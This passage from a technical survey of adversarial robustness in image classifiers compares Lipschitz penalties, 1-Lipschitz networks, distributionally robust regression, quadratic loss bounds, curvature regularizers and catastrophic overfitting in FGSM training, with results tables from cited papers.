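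Hein and Andriushchenko computed L2 guarantees for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a smooth version of ReLU, since their theorem needs continuous derivatives. The guarantee from a global Lipschitz constant averaged 13% to 24% of the guarantee from a local one on CIFAR-10, and 21% to 69% on MNIST, depending on how they regularized the network. They explain that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores around the data and changes sharply between classes. These sharp transitions then determine the global constant, which is applied even to examples far from them.

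They also trained networks with a penalty on the squared norms of these gradient differences at the training points. On MNIST the penalty improved the guarantees with similar or better accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantees were not significantly better. In a 32-layer residual network, the penalty doubled or tripled the size of the perturbation their attack needed, with slightly lower test accuracy. They had no guarantees for networks this deep, and a stronger attack might have needed a smaller perturbation.

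### Penalizing the largest gradient of the loss

Finlay and colleagues penalized the slope of the loss itself. At each training step, they added 0.1 times the largest input-gradient norm in the batch to the loss. They combined this Lipschitz penalty with one-step adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.01. In some runs they also added a tanh layer, which limits the size of the scores before the softmax. The table shows their results for ResNeXt-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 under L2 PGD. The median distance is the perturbation size at which half of the test images are misclassified.

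| Training | Clean error | Median distance | Error at 0.1 | Error at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07% | 0.09 | 53.98% | 100% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 4.28% | 0.21 | 19.13% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 3.58% | 0.30 | 13.54% | 99.92% |
| Adversarial + penalty | 4.13% | 0.31 | 12.52% | 99.89% |
| Adversarial + tanh | 3.80% | 0.61 | 12.71% | 87.19% |
| Adversarial + penalty + tanh | 4.08% | 0.56 | 12.12% | 78.59% |

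The paper's main comparison is between the first and last rows. The median distance rises from 0.09 to 0.56, and the largest loss gradient on the test images falls from 85.21 to 9.22. The rows between them show that the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. On its own, the penalty more than doubles the median distance. Added to adversarial training, it has almost no effect on the distance, whereas adding the tanh layer doubles it. With the tanh layer, the penalty mainly helps against large perturbations. According to the text, a model trained with the penalty also has the best result under an L∞ budget of 8/255, an error of 62.4%. In the detailed results, that figure belongs to adversarial training with tanh and no penalty, and adding the penalty gives 63.8%.

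A layer that limits the scores can also shrink the gradients that PGD follows, so some of the tanh layer's benefit may come from weakening the attack. Finlay and colleagues tried seven attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and found that L2 PGD was the strongest on every model. But they ran the gradient-free attack on only 1,000 images, for 5,000 iterations each.

They call their robustness guarantees verifiable, but a certificate needs an upper bound on the slope. As they acknowledge, the largest gradient on a set of test images is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the loss may be steeper between those images. Even if 9.22 were the true constant, the log 2 test could not certify an L2 budget above 0.075, less than a seventh of the median attack distance. The steepest gradient of any class probability was 1.32, and if that were a true Lipschitz constant, a bound on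 the probabilities could certify budgets up to 0.38.

Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices gives a valid upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, but for the networks in this study, the product was between 10¹² and 10²³, far too large to certify anything.

### Local Lipschitz constants, accuracy and robustness

Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on clean images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether this drop in accuracy is unavoidable. If images of different classes were closer together than twice the perturbation budget, no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 among training images and 0.220 from test to training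 images, both well above twice the usual budget of 0.031. MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet were also well separated, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

They then proved that separated classes allow a perfect robust classifier. Suppose that any two classes are at least 2r apart. Let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i, divided by r, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest f_i. The proof takes three steps:

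1. For an input of class y, f_y is 0 and every other f_j is at least 2.
2. Moving the input by less than r changes each of these values by less than 1.
3. So f_y stays below 1, every other f_j stays above 1, and the prediction does not change.

Each f_i has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so a moderate slope is enough for perfect accuracy and robustness. But the construction uses every possible input of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. With only the training images, the construction becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier, which can misclassify a test image that is far from the training images of every other class but even farther from those of its own.

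A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of classification problems, each with a classifier that has 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm learns a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on any of them, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. The problems are artificial, so this result does not show that image classification is as hard.

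Yang and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constants of trained networks. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the largest ratio of the change in the network's outputs, summed over classes, to the L∞ change in the input, and then averaged these ratios over the images. The search can miss the true maximum, so the averages are not certificates. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 10-step PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the outputs under attack, with a weight β.

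| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.7 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

Robust networks tend to have lower Lipschitz constants, but the constant alone does not predict robustness. Adversarial training has about the same constant as gradient regularization but twice the robust accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, TRADES with β = 1 had a much larger constant than gradient regularization, 2,145 against 887, but also higher robust accuracy, 79.9% against 62.1%. A network can also become too flat. In a small MNIST network, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered the constant from 7.8 to 2.9 and the robust accuracy from 96.7% to 93.7%.

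A robustness guarantee depends on the gap between class scores divided by the slope, so a smaller Lipschitz constant does not by itself strengthen the guarantee. Halving every score halves the constant, but it also halves the gap and leaves every prediction unchanged. The estimated constant also adds up changes in all the outputs, including those of classes that have no chance of overtaking the correct one.

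Robustness also depends on generalization. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced this gap. For TRADES with β = 6, it also raised robust accuracy to 52.3% and lowered the Lipschitz constant to 8.1. For adversarial training, it barely changed robust accuracy and raised the constant to 31.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that the drop in accuracy that accompanies robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent. Their separation results support this for the benchmark images, but no method they tested eliminated the drop on CIFAR-10.

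Krishnan and colleagues conclude that any given level of performance requires a minimum sensitivity to perturbations, which seems to contradict this, but they measure performance by the loss rather than by accuracy. For example, if two inputs with opposite labels are 2r apart and the score has Lipschitz constant B, the two margins add up to at most 2rB, so the average logistic loss is at least log(1 + e^(−rB)). With r = 0.5 and B = 1, the loss cannot fall below 0.474. A score with margin 0.5 at both inputs reaches this minimum and classifies both correctly under every perturbation smaller than 0.5, which is the best any classifier can do. Raising B to 10 lowers the minimum loss to 0.007 but cannot improve robustness.

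### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

No layer of a 1-Lipschitz network can increase the distance between two inputs, so neither can the whole network. This makes the global constant useful even for deep networks, where the product of ordinary weight norms would be enormous. Moving the input by an L2 distance d moves the vector of scores by at most d and changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2·d. Dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2 therefore gives a certified radius without a search for attacks.

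A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a Lipschitz bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of Lipschitz-constrained networks, compares two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

Because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot simply enlarge its scores, the scale of the loss function affects what it learns. A common choice, used for example in the object detector *LipSSD*, is

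(1/τ) × cross-entropy(τ × scores)

where τ is called the temperature. *LipSSD* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that a larger τ improves accuracy at the cost of robustness, and a smaller τ does the reverse. The two-class loss shows why. At margin m its slope has size 1/(1 + e^(τm)), which determines how strongly each example influences training.

| Temperature τ | Slope at m = −0.1 | Slope at m = 0.1 | Slope at m = 0.5 |
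|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At τ = 1, all three examples have a similar influence, so training raises the average margin even if that leaves some examples misclassified. At τ = 100, only the misclassified example matters, so training corrects errors but does not reward wider margins on correct predictions. τ matters less in an ordinary network, which can rescale its scores by changing its weights.

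*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the same temperature control for networks that label every pixel of an image. A high temperature gives the most accurate networks, but the paper chooses other values to get useful certificates while keeping enough accuracy. *LiST* (2026) instead adjusts the Lipschitz constant, which has a similar effect because multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ gives a network with constant τ. It proves that, under regularity conditions, some constant makes the network calibrated without rescaling its scores afterward. In a calibrated network, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The constant that gives the best calibration may not be the one that certifies the most images.

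Other work changes the loss more substantially. Earlier work held that cross-entropy fails to increase the margins of Lipschitz networks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) argues that the networks' limited capacity is also a cause, because it makes a large margin on every training example hard to achieve, and proposes a new loss for this reason. GloRo, a method described in *Lipschitz Thinking*, adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·Bε, where B is the network's Lipschitz constant. The top class beats "abstain" exactly when its lead over the runner-up is large enough to certify the prediction at budget ε. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes then trains the network to make certified predictions.

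The log 2 test is a poor way to certify these networks. With temperature τ, the loss at the two-class decision boundary is (log 2)/τ, but the loss can still have a slope close to 1. The largest budget the test can certify therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, even if the network and its margins stay the same.

### Worst-case distributions

Although the global Lipschitz bound is loose for an attack on a single example, it is exact for a different kind of adversary. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, consider an adversary that changes the distribution of the data. It may move any share of the probability any distance, as long as the average distance moved is at most ρ. This average is the type-1 Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If the labels cannot change, the worst average loss is

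average clean loss + ρ‖w‖

Distributionally robust logistic regression is then ordinary regularized logistic regression, and the strength of the penalty is the adversary's radius ρ.

The loss cannot exceed this value because its slope in the margin is at most 1, so moving an input by a distance d raises its loss by at most d‖w‖. To approach the limit, the adversary moves a small share of the probability very far, to where the slope is almost exactly 1. In the earlier example, with margin 6, ‖w‖₁ = 10 and an average L∞ distance of 0.5:

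| Share of probability moved | Distance moved | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.402 |
| 1% | 50 | 4.942 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4.996 |

The limit is 5.002, the same as the global Lipschitz bound. The first row is the ordinary adversarial loss. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the cases in the later rows are impossible, and the penalty overstates what the adversary can do.

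During training, the penalty ρ‖w‖ contributes fully to the gradient even when the model is confident under attack, whereas the contribution of the term ε‖w‖ in the adversarial loss shrinks. With an L1 penalty, the gradient therefore jumps by 2ρ whenever a weight changes sign, however well the model fits the data. The penalty also keeps the optimal weights finite on separable data for any ρ > 0.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues warn that fixed labels imply that the input determines the label exactly and that every recorded label is correct, which is unrealistic in most applications. They therefore let the adversary change labels at a cost κ per unit of probability. Changing the label of an example with margin m raises its loss by exactly m, so the adversary prefers to change the labels of confident predictions. The worst average loss becomes

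average clean loss + λρ + average of max(0, m − λκ)

where λ is at least ‖w‖ and takes the value that makes the total smallest. The last term discourages very large margins. In tests with 1,000 MNIST training images and no attack, this version classified 96.7% of 5s and 6s correctly, compared with 95.7% for ordinary regularization and 94.9% for no regularization. The gains on two other pairs of digits were smaller.

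Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, combine the two adversaries. They note that ordinary adversarial training also protects against a set of distributions, those in which no part of the probability moves farther than ε. The adversarial logistic loss still has a slope of at most 1 in the margin, so the same argument applies to it. With fixed labels, the combined objective is

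average of log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖)) + ρ‖w‖

The two norms can differ. The budget ε accounts for attacks on individual inputs, and the radius ρ for the difference between the training sample and the full population. In the running example, a radius of ρ = 0.01 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.413.

In their experiments, Selvi and colleagues also allowed label changes and chose the adversary's radius by cross-validation. They trained on 1,000 MNIST images of 1s and 7s, with these average test errors over 25 runs:

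| Training | No attack | L2 attack, 128/255 | L∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.55% | 99.93% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial | 1.55% | 3.36% | 2.60% |
| Adversarial and distributional | 0.64% | 2.40% | 2.20% |

Pointwise adversarial training provides nearly all of the protection from attacks. The distributional term reduces the error further, even when there is no attack, which suggests that it mainly limits overfitting to a small training set. Adding it to adversarial training also lowered the error on all ten smaller datasets tested, under L2 attacks of size 0.05. The comparison did not include adversarial training with an ordinary, tuned norm penalty, so the results do not show how much the ability to change labels adds.

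## What do linear and quadratic approximations of the loss get wrong?

The linear approximation behind FGSM can also remove the inner maximization from adversarial training. It puts the rise in the loss at ε times the dual norm of the input gradient, so the training objective becomes

clean loss + ε‖∇ₓL‖

This is ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient. It doesn't require a search for attacks, but each update involves differentiating the input gradient with respect to the parameters.

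### The linear estimate

In logistic regression, the attack lowers the clean margin m by a = ε‖w‖, so the true adversarial loss is ℓ(m − a). The penalized loss approximates this linearly as ℓ(m) + sa, with s evaluated at m. The logistic loss is convex in the margin, so its graph lies above every tangent line and the linear estimate is always too low.

The error is largest for confident examples. In the earlier example, where the attack lowers the margin from 6 to 1, the true loss is 0.313 and the estimate is 0.015. The estimate is much better for examples that the model already gets badly wrong. At a margin of −5, the same attack raises the loss to 10.000, and the estimate is 9.973.

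Minimizing the penalized loss can therefore make a model worse under attack. Suppose an example has a margin of 1 and the attack lowers it by 2. Scaling up the weights multiplies both numbers.

| Weights multiplied by | Clean margin | Robust margin | Penalized loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.851 | 1.313 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | 0.074 | 5.007 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | 0.001 | 10.000 |

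The penalty fades because s shrinks exponentially with the margin while ‖w‖ grows only linearly. A neural network's loss can curve upward or downward as the input changes, so the linear estimate can be too low or too high.

### Small gradients from confident models

High confidence can also weaken an attack that follows the input gradient. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, demonstrates this on a CIFAR-10 network with very large scores. Almost every entry of the network's input gradient was zero, and 100-step PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the same attack much stronger, even though this changes no prediction and so cannot change the network's true robustness.

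In the paper's main tests, a version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy left this network with 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

One of the attacks in the ensemble avoids the problem by maximizing a ratio of score differences instead of cross-entropy. The numerator is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, and the denominator is the highest score minus the third-highest. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, average accuracy under the improved PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the ratio.

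### A quadratic upper bound

Adding the second-order term, ½s(1 − s)a², improves the linear estimate only a little, from 0.015 to 0.046 in the running example. The term uses the curvature at the clean margin of 6, which is 0.0025, but the curvature increases about 80-fold as the attack lowers the margin to 1.

An upper bound must allow for the largest curvature that the attack could encounter. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the linear estimate is ½a² times the second derivative at some margin between m − a and m. The second derivative of the logistic loss is never more than 1/4, so

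ℓ(m − a) ≤ ℓ(m) + sa + a²/8

The table compares the estimates for an example with a clean margin of 6.

| Margin drop a | True loss | Linear estimate | Second-order estimate | Quadratic upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 1.135 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.015 | 0.046 | 3.140 |
| 8 | 2.127 | 0.022 | 0.101 | 8.022 |

At a drop of 5, the bound is ten times the true loss but still tighter than the global Lipschitz bound, ℓ(m) + a, which is 5.002. The Lipschitz bound becomes tighter once the drop exceeds 8(1 − s), or about 7.98 here.

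In logistic regression, the last term equals ε²‖w‖²/8. For L2 attacks this is weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and it does not shrink as the model becomes confident. Minimizing the bound therefore gives finite weights even when the data are robustly separable. With one input x = 1 labeled +1 and ε = 0.5, the adversarial loss keeps falling as w grows, but the bound is lowest at about w = 2.3.

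### Training on the upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, extended the bound to any number of classes and used it as a training loss. Let p be the vector of class probabilities at the clean input, e the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and Δ the change in the scores caused by a perturbation δ. Then

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + (p − e)·Δ + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

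The factor 1/4 is half the largest possible curvature of cross-entropy as a function of the scores. In column j of the Hessian with respect to the scores, the absolute values of the entries sum to 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is at most 1/2, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1/2. With two classes whose scores move by a/2 in opposite directions, the formula reduces to the logistic bound.

The bound holds for any network, whatever its activation function. But it limits the loss only at the perturbation δ that the attack returns. If a single-step attack misses the worst perturbation, the bound at δ can be lower than the true adversarial loss. The bound can also penalize harmless changes. If all ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier rise by 1, the loss stays the same, but the bound rises by 2.5.

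Each training step has three parts:

1. Generate a perturbation with an existing attack, such as FGSM or PGD.
2. Compute the network's scores for the clean and perturbed inputs.
3. Update the parameters with the gradient of the upper bound.

The "static" version uses the bound throughout training. The "decreasing" version averages the bound with the ordinary loss on the perturbed input, giving the bound weight 1 − t/T at epoch t of T. You and Lee introduced this version because the bound tends to produce larger gradients, which can reduce clean accuracy late in training. In the running example, the slope with respect to the margin drop is 1.25 for the bound and 0.27 for the true loss.

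The next table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last three rows are variants of FGSM. N-FGSM adds strong noise before the attack, FGSM-CKPT varies the step size, and FGSM-RS starts from a random point.

| Attack used in training | Ordinary loss | Static bound | Decreasing bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53% / 48.33% | 80.24% / 49.91% | 82.78% / 49.02% |
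| N-FGSM | 81.21% / 45.17% | 80.76% / 47.00% | 80.77% / 46.60% |
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.02% / 37.22% | 87.63% / 41.53% | 88.56% / 39.85% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% / 43.34% | 71.13% / 38.48% | 72.90% / 39.31% |

With PGD, the static bound raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and training time by 13%. TRADES without the bound reached slightly higher robust accuracy (50.16%) but took longer to train.

You and Lee attribute the decline with FGSM-RS to the poor perturbations it generates. This explanation is uncertain, because the static bound improved FGSM-RS at budgets of 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255. At 8/255, it also improved FGSM-RS in a larger network, from 45.18% to 46.65%, whereas the decreasing bound reduced the result to 36.78%. The results have no error bars, so variation between training runs may account for some of these changes.

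With PGD, the benefit of the static bound shrank from 2.1 points at a budget of 4/255 to 0.7 points at 16/255. A larger perturbation usually changes the scores more, which makes the bound looser.

You and Lee also measured the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input, averaged over 1,000 test images. It was generally smaller in networks trained with the bound, so the method seems to flatten the loss with respect to the input, even though it tends to increase the parameter gradients during training.

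### Penalizing curvature in the input

Earlier methods tried to make the linear estimate more accurate by changing the network. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) fine-tuned ordinary networks on adversarial examples and found that the curvature of the loss in the input fell sharply. Weak and strong attacks then became almost equally effective, because one gradient step finds most of what twenty steps can find when the loss is nearly linear in the input. Under an L∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy against one-step FGSM and 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it had 61.0% and 56.9%.

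To explain why low curvature might help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed that the loss around an input is exactly quadratic. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and c the difference between log 2 and the clean loss. The smallest L2 perturbation that raises the loss to log 2 then has a size of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

An upper bound of the same form replaces ‖g‖ with the size of g's component along the direction of greatest curvature. Both bounds increase as ν falls if the gradient and clean loss stay the same.

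The lower bound can fail when the loss is not quadratic. In the running example, with ‖w‖₂ = 10, the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, so the two bounds coincide at 2.27. This is much closer than the linear estimate of 27.9, but it is still almost four times the true distance to the decision boundary, 0.6.

Their regularizer, CURE, penalizes the change in the input gradient over a short step:

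‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient, and h is a fixed distance. A finite step matters for ReLU networks because their scores are piecewise linear in the input, so second derivatives at a single point miss nearby changes in slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most along its gradient. They used the penalty to fine-tune ordinary networks for 20 epochs. It takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

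| Network on CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | CURE, 20-step PGD | Adversarial training, 20-step PGD | CURE, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 43.7% | 33.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | 41.4% | 45.8% | 38.5% |

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked the larger network, its accuracy was 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients. Later AutoAttack results were 2.6 and 2.9 points below the original figures. In the same evaluation, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell by a similar 3.0 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

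Most of CURE's robustness was therefore real, although the method never trains on the loss at adversarial examples. This supports Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' claim that lower curvature helps cause robustness and is not just a side effect of adversarial training. But CURE remained well behind adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that their second-order analysis may miss higher-order effects, or that they did not find the best settings.

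### Penalizing the error of the linear estimate

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error of the linear estimate within the whole budget:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|

By the definition of γ, the loss can then change by at most |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ for any perturbation within the budget. This holds for any differentiable loss. In the running example, γ is 0.298, and adding it to the linear estimate of 0.015 gives the true loss of 0.313. A model that is confident but not robust has a small gradient and a large γ, so a penalty on γ catches a case that a gradient penalty misses.

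Computing γ requires another inner maximization, and stopping the search early can underestimate γ. Qin and colleagues found that a few steps were enough for training. Their method, local linearity regularization (LLR), minimizes the clean loss plus a multiple of γ and a multiple of |δ·∇ₓL(x)|, where δ is the perturbation that gives γ. They used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the method assumes a smooth loss.

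They also measured γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With one or two PGD steps per update, γ was around 10, so the loss was extremely nonlinear near the training images. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. GradAlign, a later method, has a similar purpose and works by keeping the direction of the input gradient consistent near each image.

The table compares WideResNet-40-8 networks with softplus on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The strongest attack targets every wrong class in turn.

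| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak attack, 20 steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training did best under the weak attack but came third under the strongest. CURE did better in this comparison than in its original paper. Qin and colleagues credit the learning-rate schedule for most of the improvement in their versions of earlier methods.

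AutoAttack later measured 52.84% accuracy for an LLR network, almost the same as the reported 52.81%. Of the 49 networks in that evaluation, it was the only one whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Thirteen others lost more than 10 points. Qin and colleagues had originally tested their network unusually thoroughly, with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

On ImageNet, LLR trained five times as fast as adversarial training and reached 47% accuracy on 1,000 test images at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The AutoAttack evaluation did not include this network.

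### A reflected loss for the attack

Some proofs replace the logistic loss with a more convenient function, much as Liu and colleagues simplified it by fixing the norm of w. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, changed only the function that the attack maximizes, from log(1 + e^(−m)) to the reflected loss

−log(1 + e^m)

The parameter updates still use the logistic loss. With two classes, the logistic and reflected losses both decrease as the margin rises, so the same perturbation is worst for both, and the exact adversarial loss does not change. But at a margin of 6, the slope of the logistic loss has size 0.0025, while that of the reflected loss has size 0.9975. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore moves 400 times as far with the reflected loss, whereas an attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes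 the same step with either.

Mianjy and Arora's experiments on MNIST 0s and 1s fit this explanation. Under an L2 budget of 2, an ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 0.3% against standard PGD and 25.6% against PGD on the reflected loss. For FGSM and an iterative sign-based attack, the two losses gave the same error rates.

The reflected loss is also concave in the score, which makes it possible to prove that PGD finds strong attacks. Mianjy and Arora analyze networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a slope α between 0 and 1 and leave positive values unchanged. They train only the hidden layer, and assume L2 attacks and data that a linear classifier can separate by a margin larger than the attack budget. They then bound the number of training and attack steps needed for a small robust error. The result holds for any network width, while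 earlier proofs required particular widths and starting weights and assumed a perfect attack.

However, their robust error counts only attacks that push the margin below −β, after scaling the hidden weights to norm 1. With k hidden units and output weights of ±κ, the theorem requires

β ≥ 2(1 − α)·εκ√k

A perturbation within the budget can lower this margin by at most εκ√k. The leaky ReLU slope α is usually far below 1/2, and for any α below 1/2, β exceeds this bound, so the theorem's robust error includes only examples that the network misclassifies without an attack. Mianjy and Arora point out that a smaller κ allows a smaller β, but it also reduces the effect of every attack in the same proportion. β can be zero, and the guarantee can cover all attacks, only when α = 1, which makes the network linear.

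The convergence proof does not apply to PGD on the ordinary logistic loss. The reflected loss is also not equivalent to cross-entropy when there are more than two classes, because the attacker must choose which wrong class to favor. Mianjy and Arora choose the one with the highest score and give an example where this fails. Three classes have scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, which equal 2, 1 and 0 at x = (1, 0), so the method favors the second class. With an L2 budget of 0.3, the second class cannot overtake the first, but the third does at (1, 0.3).

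The choice of loss made little difference to training on CIFAR-10. With 16 attack steps at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.92% with the ordinary loss and 48.79% with the reflected one.

### From the hinge loss to the logistic loss

Shi, Liu and colleagues asked whether a network can fit every adversarial training example and still be robust on new data (*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, 2024). Their main proof uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is exactly zero for any margin m of at least 1. They construct a ReLU network whose score equals the correct training label throughout the L∞ budget around each training input and approximates the best possible classifier elsewhere. This network has zero adversarial hinge loss on the training data, so it is a global minimum.

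The logistic loss is never zero, so Shi and colleagues multiply the network's scores by log(1/β), where β is between 0 and 1. Every training example then has a robust margin of at least log(1/β) and an adversarial loss of at most log(1 + β), which is less than β. If β = 0.01, the scores grow by a factor of 4.6 and the loss is at most 0.00995. Scaling the scores doesn't change the network's predictions, so the upper bounds on test error still hold.

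Contrary to the theorem's wording, these scaled networks are not global minima, because a smaller β always gives a lower loss. Scaling also makes the scores change faster with the input, so their Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the training loss approaches zero.

Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the robust test error of networks that minimize the hinge loss, but they do not extend it to the logistic loss. Their proof also works for the logistic loss if the average adversarial loss over n training examples is below (log 2)/n. Every individual loss is then below log 2, so the network classifies all perturbed training inputs correctly, which is all the proof requires.

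The theorems assume that the budget ε is less than a sixth of the smallest distance between the n training inputs and that the classes are well separated. The upper bound on the excess robust error is roughly 3Jn(4ε)^d, where d is the number of input values and J is the highest density of the data relative to a uniform distribution. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, n(4ε)^d is less than 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰. Whether the bound is small therefore depends almost entirely on J, which would be extremely large if real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

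The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that Shi and colleagues cite as motivation, adversarial training reached almost zero robust error on the training images but nearly 50% on the test images.

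## When does adversarial training make the loss steeper around the data?

Single-step adversarial training lowers the loss at one perturbed input per example. The loss can curve so sharply near the data that the single step overshoots the high-loss region and lands on an input the network classifies correctly. The training loss is then low, although much smaller perturbations cause misclassification.

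### How curvature lowers the single-step loss

Suppose that moving a fraction k of the way along the FGSM step changes an example's margin to

m(k) = 2 − 11k + 12k²

The margin is 2 at the original input and 3 at the end of the step, but it is negative between k = 1/4 and k = 2/3. The table compares this example with one whose margin falls steadily from 2 to 1.

| | Steady margin | Curved margin |
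|---|---|---|
| Loss at the original input | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Loss at the FGSM example | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Highest loss along the step | 0.313 | 0.987 |
| Slope of the loss at the original input | 0.12 | 1.31 |

FGSM training favors the curved margin, even though its loss is 11 times as steep at the data and its worst loss is three times as high. Later updates do little to correct this because the FGSM example has a logistic weight of 0.047 and so contributes little to the parameter gradient. The weight at the worst point along the step is 0.627.

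This problem cannot occur in logistic regression because the score is linear in the input. It is less likely in multi-step training because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and reverses direction once the loss starts to fall.

### What happens during training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case of catastrophic overfitting when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so FGSM's single step had been producing nearly the worst perturbation.

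Tracking clean accuracy does not reveal catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved checkpoints of a similar network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, tested 100 points along the FGSM step for each image to see what single-step training missed. They counted the images that the network classified correctly at both ends of the step but misclassified somewhere between. Such images appeared in the same epoch that PGD accuracy collapsed. When they disappeared for a while later in the run, robustness returned. The mean squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, which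 corresponds to gradients about six times as long.

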